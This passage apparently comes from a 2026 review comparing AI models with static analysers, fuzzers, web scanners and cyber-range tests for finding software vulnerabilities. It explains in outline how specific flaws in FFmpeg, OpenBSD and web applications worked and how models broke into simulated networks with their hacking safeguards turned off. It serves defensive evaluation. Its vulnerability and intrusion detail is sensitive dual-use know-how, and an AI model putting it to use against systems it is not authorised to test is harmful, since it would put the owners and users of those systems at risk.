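*How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (Tal, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed results by flaw type. The earlier Snyk study used the output of Snyk's own analyser as the list of correct answers. For this one, Snyk employees instead assembled 108 flaws in 20 web applications of up to 60,000 lines and confirmed each flaw with a working exploit. For most of the flaws, a report had to identify both where the untrusted data entered and where it did damage, each to within two lines.

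Snyk Code found 89 of the flaws. Claude Code, running its built-in security review with the model Opus 5, found 85, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Snyk Code found 16 that Claude Code missed, and Claude Code found 12 that Snyk Code missed, so together they found 101.

The table shows the flaw types where the two differed most clearly, plus path traversal, where they were close. In an open redirect, a link to a trusted site sends the visitor to a different site. Prototype pollution lets outside input alter a template that many objects in a JavaScript program share. A slow-pattern flaw lets certain inputs make a program's text matching very slow. Mass assignment lets a form change fields it shouldn't, such as the user's own role.

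| Flaw type | Total | Snyk Code | Claude Code, built-in review | Claude Code, plain audit prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 16 | 16 | 14 | not reported |
| Open redirect | 11 | 11 | 5 | 9 |
| Prototype pollution | 6 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Slow pattern | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| IDOR or mass assignment | 3 | 0 | 3 | not reported |

Claude Code's built-in review instructions account for much of the model's apparent weakness on some types of flaw, including open redirects, where rules seem much better than models. The model is instructed to report open redirects and prototype pollution only when it is extremely confident, and to ignore slow patterns altogether. When Tal and colleagues replaced those instructions with their own audit prompt and ran the same model again, it found 16 of 20 flaws of these three types, up from 9.

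With the new prompt, the model also found more flaws overall, catching 93 of 105 on the 19 applications it completed, compared with 83 under the built-in review and 87 for Snyk Code. The new prompt cost about a third less to run than the built-in review. This was a single run, so the lead of six flaws over Snyk Code is weak evidence that the model was better.

The results for permission flaws agree with the clinic example and the Android samples, though there were only three cases here. Snyk Code still did better on data flow within a single file, finding 40 of 46 flaws while Claude Code's built-in review found 32, but more than half of Claude Code's misses were of types that its instructions restricted. Where data moved between files, Claude Code found 53 of 62 flaws and Snyk Code found 49. Claude Code also found two SQL injections and two command injections that Snyk Code had missed, so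 rules are no longer the only reliable way to find these flaws.

The AI tools in the study also reported at least seven real flaws that were on neither Snyk Code's list nor the researchers' own. In six of them, data passed through a third-party library, and in four it crossed from the server to the browser. Analysers often stop tracking data at these points because their rules cover only one language and the application's own code. Models can sometimes keep tracking it, since their training may have covered what a popular library does, but they are far from reliable. Five of the 108 flaws involved cross-site scripting that ran from server to browser, and Claude Code found two of them while Snyk Code found none.

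These results may not carry over to ordinary software. Some of the flaws came from deliberately vulnerable applications, and Tal and colleagues planted the others with the help of AI models, including some from the families they later tested. A model may more easily recognise a flaw that a similar model wrote. Some of the planting prompts also included examples from a Snyk database, which could have helped Snyk Code. Snyk Code was the only conventional analyser in the test, so the results provide little evidence about CodeQL or Semgrep.

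### How the gap has moved since 2025

Models have improved most clearly at giving line numbers. Those in the C# study gave the wrong location for every flaw, whereas Claude Code with Opus 5 found 79 of Snyk's 108 flaws even when a match required the exact line. Codex Security, OpenAI's dedicated security scanner, was less precise. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it named the right file for 80 of the flaws but was within two lines of the flaw for only 34. It typically pointed a few lines too high, often at the start of the function.

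False alarms seem to have become less of a problem too. For the flaw types covered in the Snyk study, 81% of Claude Code's reports matched a known flaw, compared with 69% of Snyk Code's. The 81% is far above the 14% in Semgrep's test, but much of the difference may come from the applications tested. The Snyk study used applications full of planted flaws, while Semgrep's test used working software whose developers had presumably fixed the easy ones.

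The analyser is still much faster. Snyk Code scanned all 20 applications in 8 minutes and gave identical results each time. The AI tools with comparable scores took 2.4 to 8.9 hours.

Progress looks slower on Pellew and Raza's collection of 26 deliberately vulnerable Python applications. The F1 and F3 scores they published in March 2026 imply that Claude Sonnet 4.6 found about 50% of the flaws. Hasan's *We benchmarked 24 SAST tools on ~700 real vulnerabilities* gives later results from the same company, apparently on the same applications. GPT-5.5 found 58% of the flaws and Claude Opus 4.8 found 52%, compared with 19% for Semgrep, 17% for Snyk and 6% for SonarQube. Semgrep warns that tests on such applications overstate models' ability, because many write-ups about the applications are online and their file names sometimes reveal the flaw.

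Snyk's analyser found 17% of the flaws in a competitor's test and 82% in its own company's. Models found three times as many flaws as the analyser in the competitor's test but slightly fewer in Snyk's. The difference between the tests is larger than any improvement in models that these studies record, so a claim that models have overtaken static analysers depends more on the choice of test than on the year.

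## Can models find what fuzzers and scanners missed in well-tested software?

General-purpose models have found hundreds of real flaws in software that developers had fuzzed and scanned for years. The number varies greatly between projects, from 271 in one release of the Firefox browser to one minor flaw in a scan of the download tool curl. These results show that models can add to the older tools, but are much weaker evidence that models could replace them, because developers had already fixed most of what the older tools could find.

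### Why running a line of code doesn't always reveal its flaw

FFmpeg, which many programs use to decode video, is one of the most heavily fuzzed software projects. In early 2026, Claude Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in it. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

Carlini and colleagues explain that each frame in the H.264 video format consists of one or more slices, which FFmpeg numbers as it decodes them. FFmpeg also keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to. One number in the table means "no slice here yet", but nothing stopped the slice counter from reaching that number. If it did, FFmpeg would treat an empty position as part of the current slice and write data outside the memory it had reserved. The flaw stayed hidden because ordinary video has only a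 handful of slices per frame, so the counter never gets near that number.

The five million runs had therefore probably tested the line with the same few low values. The table can hold 65,536 different numbers. If each run had used one of them at random, the tests would have hit the bad one about 76 times. But a fuzzer usually starts from ordinary files and makes small changes that rarely add thousands of slices. Raising the counter also doesn't help a fuzzer designed to reach new lines of code, because the first ordinary video already reaches this one.

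A model can instead start from the code, find that the counter can outgrow the table, work out which value would cause trouble, and build a test for it. A static analyser also reads the code, but a rule that flagged every large number stored in a smaller space would raise many false alarms. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) lists a similar flaw in Firefox that fuzzers had missed for years. It appeared only when a table on a web page used an unusual setting and had more rows than the layout code could count.

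The FFmpeg flaw is not especially dangerous. Carlini and colleagues think an attacker would struggle to do much with it beyond crashing the program.

### Anthropic's search in April 2026

Carlini and colleagues used a simple harness that put a program and its source code in an isolated container and gave Mythos Preview a prompt that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to check. To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, the team pointed each run at a different file, starting with those the model had ranked as most likely to contain flaws. Finally, another run of the model judged whether each reported flaw was real and important.

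The team concentrated on memory errors, partly because AddressSanitizer can confirm that an input from the model triggers one. With this kind of proof, all 112 Firefox flaws the team had reported using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 turned out to be real. Fuzzers commonly rely on the same checker, so the two methods differ mainly in how they choose inputs. But the checker can't confirm that a permission check is missing or show how serious a memory error is.

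Mythos Preview's oldest published find was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. OpenBSD keeps a list of gaps in the data that another computer has confirmed receiving. If a single message both removed the only gap and added a new one, OpenBSD would write to a list entry that no longer existed, and the machine would crash. For that to happen, one number in the message had to test as both below a certain value and above a higher one, which is normally impossible. But OpenBSD compared numbers by subtracting them, and if they were far enough apart, the result was too big to store and came out with the wrong sign. A missing check let such a distant number through. Each mistake seems harmless alone, so a reviewer had to connect them to see the danger.

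About 1,000 runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have predicted which run would succeed, so the total is the fairer measure of what it cost to find the flaw.

In a broader test, the team ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points into roughly 1,000 projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service. They graded the worst crash from each run on a five-level severity scale. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two lowest levels, while Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each caused roughly 250 to 275. Mythos Preview also caused some crashes at higher levels, which matter more for misuse, including ten that gave full control of the program. OSS-Fuzz had already tested these projects heavily, so the remaining crashes should have been hard for a fuzzer to find. But the test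 compared models only with each other, so it can't show how many crashes a fuzzer would have found for the same money.

Human experts reviewed 198 of Mythos Preview's vulnerability reports. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of the reports and were within one level in 98%.

At the time, outsiders could check very little of this. Over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some unreleased reports so that others could later confirm it had written them by April. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* objected that nobody could tell whether the published examples were typical without knowing how many false alarms the model raised before filtering.

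### What later disclosures showed

By the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% deserved that rating.

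The second figure does not fit well with the 89% agreement in April, especially since exact agreement is the stricter standard. The 198 reports in the first sample were probably easier to rate than later ones. The 90.6% is a good result and partly answers the objection about false alarms. But it covers only reports that the model rated as serious, and does not show how many false leads the model discarded.

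Most of the flaws Anthropic had disclosed by 22 May had no known patch more than five months later. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes the company's count for that date, when it had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 projects and knew that 97 had been patched. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 to 680 projects and knew of 629 patches. Even if all 629 were for flaws disclosed by 22 May, they would cover fewer than half of those flaws.

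Anthropic said it had made 26,153 findings, but five months after the launch, VulnCheck (2026), an outside company that tracks vulnerabilities, counted only 2,736 entries in Anthropic's public ledger. Developers had fixed 202 of them, and Anthropic had withdrawn 245.

A missing patch doesn't mean a report was wrong. Anthropic says some maintainers asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes, and that it probably misses patches that projects release without an announcement. Still, Anthropic had disclosed at most about a fifth of its claimed findings to developers by November. The evidence for the rest is Anthropic's own count and the samples reviewers have checked.

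### One vulnerability in curl

In May 2026 someone with access to Mythos used it to scan curl, which transfers data over the internet and has more than 20 billion installations. The resulting report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. According to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), curl's security team found that one was a real vulnerability of low severity, one was an ordinary bug, and three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already described. The report also described about 20 ordinary bugs, with few false alarms.

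Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it found more, or more advanced, flaws than earlier AI tools. But he also wrote that AI analysers in general are "significantly better" at finding security flaws than any traditional analyser.

The second judgement is based on experience from the previous eight to ten months, when three AI tools (AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security) prompted between 200 and 300 fixes in curl, probably including a dozen or more for vulnerabilities. The project was already fuzzing its code, running CodeQL and several other analysers, and fixing everything they reported. In 2025, a researcher sent the project the first long list from ZeroPath, which contained over 200 possible problems. About 50 led to fixes, and the rest were false alarms or too minor to fix.

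Stenberg's *A new breed of analyzers* suggests why the older tools missed these. Most analysers need a working build of the program, and curl can be built in too many combinations to scan them all. An AI tool can read the code for every combination without building any of them. It can also compare the code with its comments and with the rules of an internet protocol. One tool found that curl's code for the old Telnet protocol failed to mark a special character as the protocol requires. This can garble a connection without crashing the program, so a fuzzer that checks only for crashes would miss it.

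Mythos therefore searched code from which other AI tools had already removed many of the easier flaws, as Stenberg acknowledges. According to the scan's report, the model also checked each suspected flaw by rereading the source, whereas in Anthropic's own method, Carlini and colleagues had it run the program. One scan of an unusually well-maintained project is weak evidence about the model's limits.

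The scan had not found everything. curl's June release fixed a record 18 vulnerabilities. AISLE (2026) says that it found six of them, researchers using Anthropic's models found one, and researchers using OpenAI's models found one. On 24 August Stenberg reported that Mythos and Codex Security could find nothing more. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, says that AISLE then submitted 29 reports within days, and that curl's team accepted six as vulnerabilities, all of low severity.

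In October, Stenberg announced 22 more curl vulnerabilities (*Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, 2026). One was of high severity, only the third that the project had rated so seriously since 2021. An empty list from one tool had clearly not meant that the code was free of vulnerabilities.

The most recent scan came from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service for important open-source projects. Anthropic doesn't officially say which model the scanner uses. In November the scanner reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl, and Stenberg gives the curl team's verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

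| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Wrong, with a proposed fix that would have created the flaw | 1 |

41 of the 45 reports (91%) identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability, partly because curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as one. Stenberg also calls the reported problems "more theoretical" than the ones that users run into and report. The scanner is good at finding mistakes in the code but poor at judging whether they matter, as the severity figures from May also suggest.

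### Hundreds of flaws in Firefox

By contrast, Mozilla, which makes Firefox, went from fixing 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025 to fixing 423 in April 2026. The table shows where those 423 came from. The figures for the last three groups are approximate because Mozilla says those groups split 111 bugs roughly equally.

| How Mozilla learned of the bug | Bugs fixed in April 2026 |
|---|---|
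| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Reports from outside | 41 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other models in the same harness | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other techniques | about 37 |

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity. Some were 15 or 20 years old. An attacker who already controlled the process that displays a web page could use several of them to break out into the rest of the browser. Such flaws are notoriously hard to find by fuzzing.

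Mozilla had changed its method as well as its model. In earlier experiments, it had asked GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to look for flaws by reading risky code, but the false alarms made this impractical. The new harness, built on Mozilla's existing fuzzing systems, lets a model write and run tests, so it can discard guesses that the tests don't confirm. Mozilla had already found many flaws this way with Opus 4.6 before it tried Mythos Preview. It credits both better models and better harnesses but doesn't report how much each contributed.

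The harness probably also explains some of the difference between Firefox and curl. Mozilla's engineers refined their system over many rounds and ran it in parallel on many files, while curl received a report from a single scan. Firefox is also a far larger program and has to run whatever code a website sends, so there are many more places where it could have a serious flaw.

The two projects also count differently. Mozilla rates a bug as high severity if it causes certain kinds of memory error during normal browsing, and doesn't usually check whether anyone could exploit it. This makes sense for a browser maker, because checking can take longer than fixing the bug. But curl's team would probably have classed some of the 271 as ordinary bugs.

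Firefox may be more typical than curl. In *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026), ISRG, the non-profit behind the Let's Encrypt certificate service, expects models to find many flaws in most projects. It says that projects designed and tested so well that models find little are rare.

### Could small models have found the same flaws?

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, published soon after Anthropic's announcement, Stanislav Fort argued that much of this ability was already cheap and widely available. Fort works for AISLE, which sells an AI system that finds and fixes vulnerabilities. He took the functions containing two of Mythos Preview's best-known finds and showed each to eight smaller models in a single prompt. All eight recognised a memory error in the FreeBSD operating system. One of them uses only 3.6 billion of its weights at a time and costs $0.11 per million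 tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was harder, and one model explained it fully while another came close.

Fort concluded that the system around a model matters more than the model. He argued that a good harness can narrow the search to the right function, and that cheap models can be run on all of the code. He said he had not tested whether small models could find the flaws in a complete program.

An obvious objection is that choosing which function to examine is most of the work. In Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026), researchers gave five models the whole file containing each flaw, and then the flawed function alone, with eight runs each time. Semgrep also argues that Fort's prompts gave away too much about how the flaws worked. The table shows how many of the three flagship models' runs identified the right flaw, at least in part, as their main finding.

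| Model | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function only | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Even when given the function, the five models identified all three parts of the OpenBSD flaw in only 4 of 40 runs, and in one of those 4 the model then declared the code safe. Giving a model a whole file is still a big hint, since a real search has to choose among all the files in a project.

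Eight runs are too few to prove that a model can't find a flaw. A model with a 5% chance of success on each run would still fail all eight about two-thirds of the time. Vidoc Security got better results with two of the same models, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Its *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reports that both reproduced the FreeBSD flaw, only Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD one, and neither fully reproduced the FFmpeg one. Scanning a file cost less than $30. But Vidoc knew which flaws it was looking for, which makes it much easier to choose what to scan and to recognise success.

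False alarms are a bigger problem for Fort's argument. After a reader pointed out that one of the small models still reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD function, Fort tested six models three times each on both versions. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the old version, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired version. Only one model was right every time. A cheap model can scan a whole project for very little money, but with a false alarm rate anywhere near that high, the real flaws would be hard to pick out from the false ones.

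Running the program could filter out the false alarms, as it did for Anthropic and Mozilla. The model would then have to build an input that triggers the flaw, which is harder than describing it and was not part of Fort's test.

AISLE's own record better supports his view that the system matters. Its product had found 15 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and it found flaws in curl after Mythos had failed to find any. In August 2026, AISLE announced six high or critical vulnerabilities in FFmpeg, a program that Carlini and colleagues had already searched with several hundred runs. But AISLE says only that it uses a range of models, so these successes don't show that small models are enough.

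### Finding what a tool missed is not the same as matching it

Suppose a program has 100 flaws and a fuzzer finds 60 of them, which the developers fix. A model then searches the repaired program and finds 20 of the remaining 40. Finding 20 flaws that the fuzzer missed is a real achievement and useful to the developers. But the first 60 were fixed before the model searched, so the result doesn't show whether it would have found 55 of them or only 5.

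In nearly every search described here, other tools had already checked the software. FFmpeg, curl, Firefox and the OSS-Fuzz projects had all been fuzzed for years before a model searched them. The same reasoning applies when one AI tool follows another. Fort presents the August results on curl as a six-to-zero win for AISLE over Mythos, but curl had already fixed what Mythos found in May. The result shows that AISLE could find flaws Mythos had missed, but not that it would have found the one Mythos caught.

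There is some direct evidence that models and fuzzers find overlapping sets of bugs. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team*, about the earlier work with Claude, says that some of the less serious findings were of a kind fuzzing traditionally catches, while others were logic errors that fuzzers had missed. The April figures also suggest that the overlap is incomplete. Mythos Preview accounted for about 308 fixes that month, but fuzzing and other techniques still accounted for about 37, at least as many as Mozilla used to fix in a typical month from all sources. Some of those 37 may have been in code that the model had not yet examined, so it might have found them eventually.

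A model that makes striking discoveries can still do badly on known flaws. In Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, Mythos came 15th of 17 set-ups for recall on insecure direct object references, the kind of missing ownership check in the clinic example. An older Claude model found 69% more of them with the same precision. The test was not quite fair to Mythos, because it ran inside a product that looks for many types of flaw at once and Semgrep scored its answers by a different method.

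Researchers could test whether a model can match a fuzzer by giving it a version of a program from before fuzzing began and counting how many of the fuzzer's later finds it reports. But those flaws and their fixes are now public, so the model may have learned them in training. A cleaner test would run both tools on new code as developers write it and record every flaw each one finds, including those found by both. Mozilla plans to have its models scan each change to Firefox as it arrives, which could produce such a record if its fuzzers examine the same changes.

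## Can models test running websites as well as dedicated scanners?

Systems built on general-purpose models can find flaws in running websites that dedicated scanners don't, especially missing permission checks and broken business rules. There is much weaker evidence that they can check a whole site as thoroughly as a scanner or find the same flaws on every run.

### What a tester can learn from outside

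Someone testing a live website sees only its responses, not the functions in its source code. To discover the missing ownership check on the dental clinic's website, an outside tester has to find the appointment page, notice that its address contains a number, log in as two patients, and request one patient's appointment from the other's account.

Even then, an odd response isn't proof of a flaw, because many modern sites answer almost any request with a success code and the same generic page. Dahiya and colleagues, whose study of code samples came up earlier, also tested live websites. Under their rule, agents confirm this kind of flaw only if the response contains the other user's data, an ordinary request doesn't return that data, and the response isn't the generic page. The tester also has to keep track of which login is which, because a model that confuses the two accounts could report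 a flaw when a patient is only reading their own appointment.

A conventional dynamic scanner follows links, lists the forms and other inputs, and sends each one a stored set of test inputs. *AWE* (2026), which presents a model-based web tester, describes such scanners as excellent at finding well-understood injection flaws. But they can't devise a new test when a site filters its input in an unusual way, and they raise false alarms when harmless behaviour resembles a known sign of a flaw. The clinic's flaw produces no such sign, because the response is a normal appointment page.

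*WebMaze* (Zeng, Luo and Li, 2026) examined six model-driven scanners and found the same loop in each. The system reads a page or response, chooses its next action based on what it has already tried, and records the result. This lets a model log in, work through an order from basket to payment, and check whether a particular user should have been able to do what they just did. The model also decides what to test, whereas a conventional scanner follows its list.

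### Five applications and four set-ups

Dahiya and colleagues built five web applications with a total of 118 known flaws. The smallest, a banking site, has 7 flaws, and the largest, a data service, has 45. Overall, there is about one flaw for every address that accepts requests, far more than a tester would expect on a real site.

The team compared four set-ups. The counts in the table are all for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

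| Set-up | What the model works with | Flaws found, of 118 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions alone | A command line, files and the ability to send web requests | 17 (14%) |
| Security tools | The same, plus an automated browser and Burp Suite | 36 (31%) |
| Expert method | The same tools, plus a written testing procedure for each type of flaw | 83 (70%) |
| Fixed checks | No added tools; the model helps to plan tests, and ordinary code decides whether a flaw is real | 68 (58%) |

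The paper's abstract gives much lower figures for frontier models, 4% to 8% with instructions alone and 10% to 19% with security tools. These don't match the published counts. The highest figure in each range does match Claude Code's results on just two of the applications, where it found 4 of 53 flaws with instructions alone and 10 with security tools, so the abstract may describe an earlier, smaller version of the test.

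The abstract gives the expert method's result in a different measure, saying that detection rose above 50% "per-family". A per-family rate is the share of flaws found within one type, such as SQL injection, while the figures for the first two set-ups are shares of all the known flaws. If a site has 20 flaws and an agent tests for types that cover 10 of them and finds 6, its average per-family rate might be about 60%, but it has found only 30% of the total.

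The two measures can give very different results, as the fixed checks show. On the online shop, a breakdown by type lists 18 of 18 flaws as found, but the shop has 32 known flaws, so the real share was 56%. The breakdown also lists 4 of 4 business logic flaws as found, although the full inventory has seven. When all the set-ups are scored on the same measure, the expert method raised the total from 31% to 70%, which is a large improvement but less than the fourfold one that Dahiya and colleagues report.

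The choice of model still mattered with the expert method. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, using the same procedures, found 48 of the 118 flaws and raised 45 false alarms. It found 12 of 13 flaws on a product catalogue but only 10 of 45 on the data service. In longer runs, it lost track of the task and began to repeat tests or try addresses at random.

Dahiya and colleagues don't report how many false alarms Claude Code raised alongside its 83 real findings. Their claims about the fixed checks conflict. One passage describes confirmation code that "cannot produce false positives by construction", while another gives a false positive rate of under 20%.

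Dahiya and colleagues generated some of the training data for their company's own security models from the same test applications, so good results for those models on these applications would mean little. Claude Code's results don't have that problem, but the team wrote both the applications and the testing procedures, which may fit each other unusually well. Dahiya and colleagues also treat GPT-5.4's refusals as evidence that frontier models aren't ready for security work. Those refusals can't explain the counts in the table, because the counts don't include that model.

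The study's main limitation is that nobody ran a scanner alone, so it can't show whether the model matches one. Burp Suite includes a scanner, but here it was only a tool for the model to use. Claude Code found 36 flaws with Burp Suite and a browser, and an experienced person using Burp Suite might have found more or fewer. The study is still useful evidence of how much help a model needs.

### A benchmark that includes a conventional scanner

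ProjectDiscovery, a security company, did include one when it tested its own AI product, Neo. *Inside the benchmark*, by Chaddha and Cao, describes three applications that the company built with AI coding tools: a patient portal, a bank and an insurance claims system. Each has five kinds of user with different permissions. The company's researchers checked every finding by hand and confirmed 74 flaws.

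| Tool | What it examined | Real flaws, of 74 | False alarms | Critical or high severity, of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neo | Source code and running application | 66 | 5 | 21 |
| Claude Code | Source code | 41 | 24 | 13 |
| Invicti | Running application | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Snyk | Source code | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Invicti was the only conventional dynamic scanner, and it found nothing above the lowest severity level. One of the serious flaws it missed let users of the insurance system keep using the site after an administrator had closed their accounts. Neo found this by logging in as a customer, closing that customer's account from an administrator's session, and then trying the customer's old session again. A scanner that tests requests one at a time is unlikely to try those steps in that order.

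Access to the running application also helped Neo reject false alarms. Claude Code reported that the bank's profile page might let customers make themselves administrators, because the code seemed to save whatever fields a customer submitted. Neo tested this by sending a single request. The customer's name changed but the role did not, because the software discards any field that isn't on an approved list. That list was in a different part of the code from the function that had looked dangerous.

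Invicti did better than Neo on the least serious items. It found 10 of the 12 the researchers rated informational, such as missing protective settings and outdated libraries, while Neo found 7. ProjectDiscovery had told Neo to concentrate on serious flaws, so its lower count may reflect its instructions more than its ability, but these routine checks are part of a scanner's job.

Several features of the test favoured Neo. Its maker designed the applications, judged the findings and compiled the list of flaws from what the four tools had reported, so a flaw that all four missed doesn't lower any tool's score. Neo also had extra testing time after its maker published the first results, which added four flaws to both its score and the total. Without those four, it would have found 62 of 70, still 89%.

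Invicti's poor result may not carry over to other sites. Chaddha and Cao think AI-written code rarely contains the patterns that conventional tools look for, so a scanner might find more on an older, hand-written website. They also don't describe Invicti's settings, which matter a lot for pages behind a login.

The benchmark doesn't directly test whether a general-purpose model can match a scanner, because Neo is a specialised product and Claude Code never interacted with the running applications. A fair test would give a general-purpose model and a well-configured scanner the same live sites and accounts. A short literature search found no independent comparison of this kind, though one may exist.

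### Attacks on simulated networks

A website scanner examines one application, but an attack on a company usually involves a chain of steps across many machines. The attacker might explore the network, get someone's login details, move to another computer and gain wider permissions there. No single scanner does all of this. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models on the whole chain, using simulated company networks called cyber ranges.

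One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. The model completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on another range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems.

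Within weeks, a newer version of the same model did better, completing The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. These networks were easy targets in some ways, since no defenders were active, models were not penalised for setting off alarms, and they started with access to the network.

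The AI Security Institute then built a harder range called Zero Energy. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

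Twelve successes out of twelve is strong evidence of reliability, though a model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed in all twelve attempts about one time in twenty. The conditions also helped the model. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching and that a set-up error gave the model a head start.

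Constantin reports that, besides using existing tools, the models in these runs formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired tools of their own. The institute had not seen this in its earlier ranges. A conventional scanner can't do this because its tests are fixed before it starts.

Models used to be particularly weak at long tasks. *From Capabilities to Performance* (Huang, Dave and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and three systems built on language models against deliberately vulnerable machines. The systems often repeated commands they had already completed, and success fell sharply on tasks with many steps. People also had to step in, including five times while GPT-4 was extending its access after a break-in. The Zero Energy runs lasted for hours without human help, so the best models have largely overcome this problem, at least on networks without active defenders.

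Solving a range is still different from scanning a network thoroughly. A model needs only one route through the network to solve Zero Energy, while a network's owner wants to know about every route. GPT-6.2 Astra could break in every time by exploiting the same few weaknesses, and missing the others would not lower its score.

### Coverage and repeatability

A better test of repeatability is to give a model the same set of flaws twice. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) did this by running three ordinary coding agents, all using GPT-5, twice through a set of 104 small web applications. Each application hid a secret code that an agent could normally obtain only by exploiting a flaw. Agents had to obtain the code to succeed, so false alarms couldn't count as successes.

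| Agent | First pass | Second pass | Solved in both | Solved in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 70 | 70 | 59 | 81 |
| OpenCode | 57 | 54 | 44 | 67 |
| Pi | 58 | 46 | 39 | 65 |

Codex solved the same number of applications in both passes, but each pass included 11 that it failed in the other. A site owner who ran it once would miss flaws that it could have found, without knowing which. A second pass helps and costs about $28 for the full set, but the results don't show how many passes it would take before Codex stopped finding new flaws.

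GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and Dhakal and colleagues found that newer models scored substantially higher in the same harness. The results on Zero Energy suggest that newer models may also be more consistent. A conventional scanner's results can vary too, if a page loads slowly or a login expires. But the scanner sends the same tests each time, so its owner can usually trace a difference to the site or the settings.

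Coverage is harder to measure, because a system can visit many pages without examining the important ones. Zeng and colleagues designed a defence that exploits this. It adds hidden links from a real website to a large set of fake pages that resemble the real ones. They tested it on 12 applications with three model-driven scanners, and on average 93% of the distinct pages the scanners requested were fake. Telling the scanners how the decoys worked hardly helped, as the fake share still averaged between 86% and 95%.

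A scanner can send 93% of its requests to fake pages and still see the whole real site, for example by visiting all 30 real pages and 400 decoys. But each decoy uses up time and money that could have gone to testing real pages. The experiment didn't include a conventional scanner, but one that follows every link would probably enter the decoys too. An owner testing their own site can avoid the problem by giving either kind of tool a list of the real pages, which an attacker wouldn't have.

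Models are now most useful for the parts of web testing that scanners left to their operators, such as switching between accounts, completing multi-step processes, and judging whether a response breaks the site's own rules. They need a good harness to do this reliably, and using them this way isn't cheap. Dahiya and colleagues report that the frontier-model approaches take 30 to 60 minutes and cost $15 to $30 for each of their small applications. Their fixed checks, which leave less to the model, took about 16 minutes and cost $3 to $5.

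A conventional scanner is still the better choice for sending a known set of tests to every input on a large site and repeating them after each change. It can also list the pages and inputs it tested, so the owner knows what an empty report covers. If a model reports nothing, the site might be sound, or the model might never have tried the page with the flaw. A harness can record every request the model makes, which would show what it left untested in one run, but the next run may have different gaps.

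## Can models detect attacks as well as dedicated detectors?

General-purpose models without task-specific training are nearly as good as trained classifiers at spotting phishing from an email's wording. They do worse on malware and network traffic, where they raise too many false alarms. The best of them are much better at deciding whether a detector's alert is real.

### How dedicated detectors work

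A malware signature is a short sequence of bytes unique to one malicious program, and the detector blocks any file that contains it. Suricata and Snort, two widely used network detectors, similarly check traffic against long lists of rules. Signatures work well on the attacks they describe, but attackers can often evade them with small changes to the attack, and encryption hides much network traffic from these detectors.

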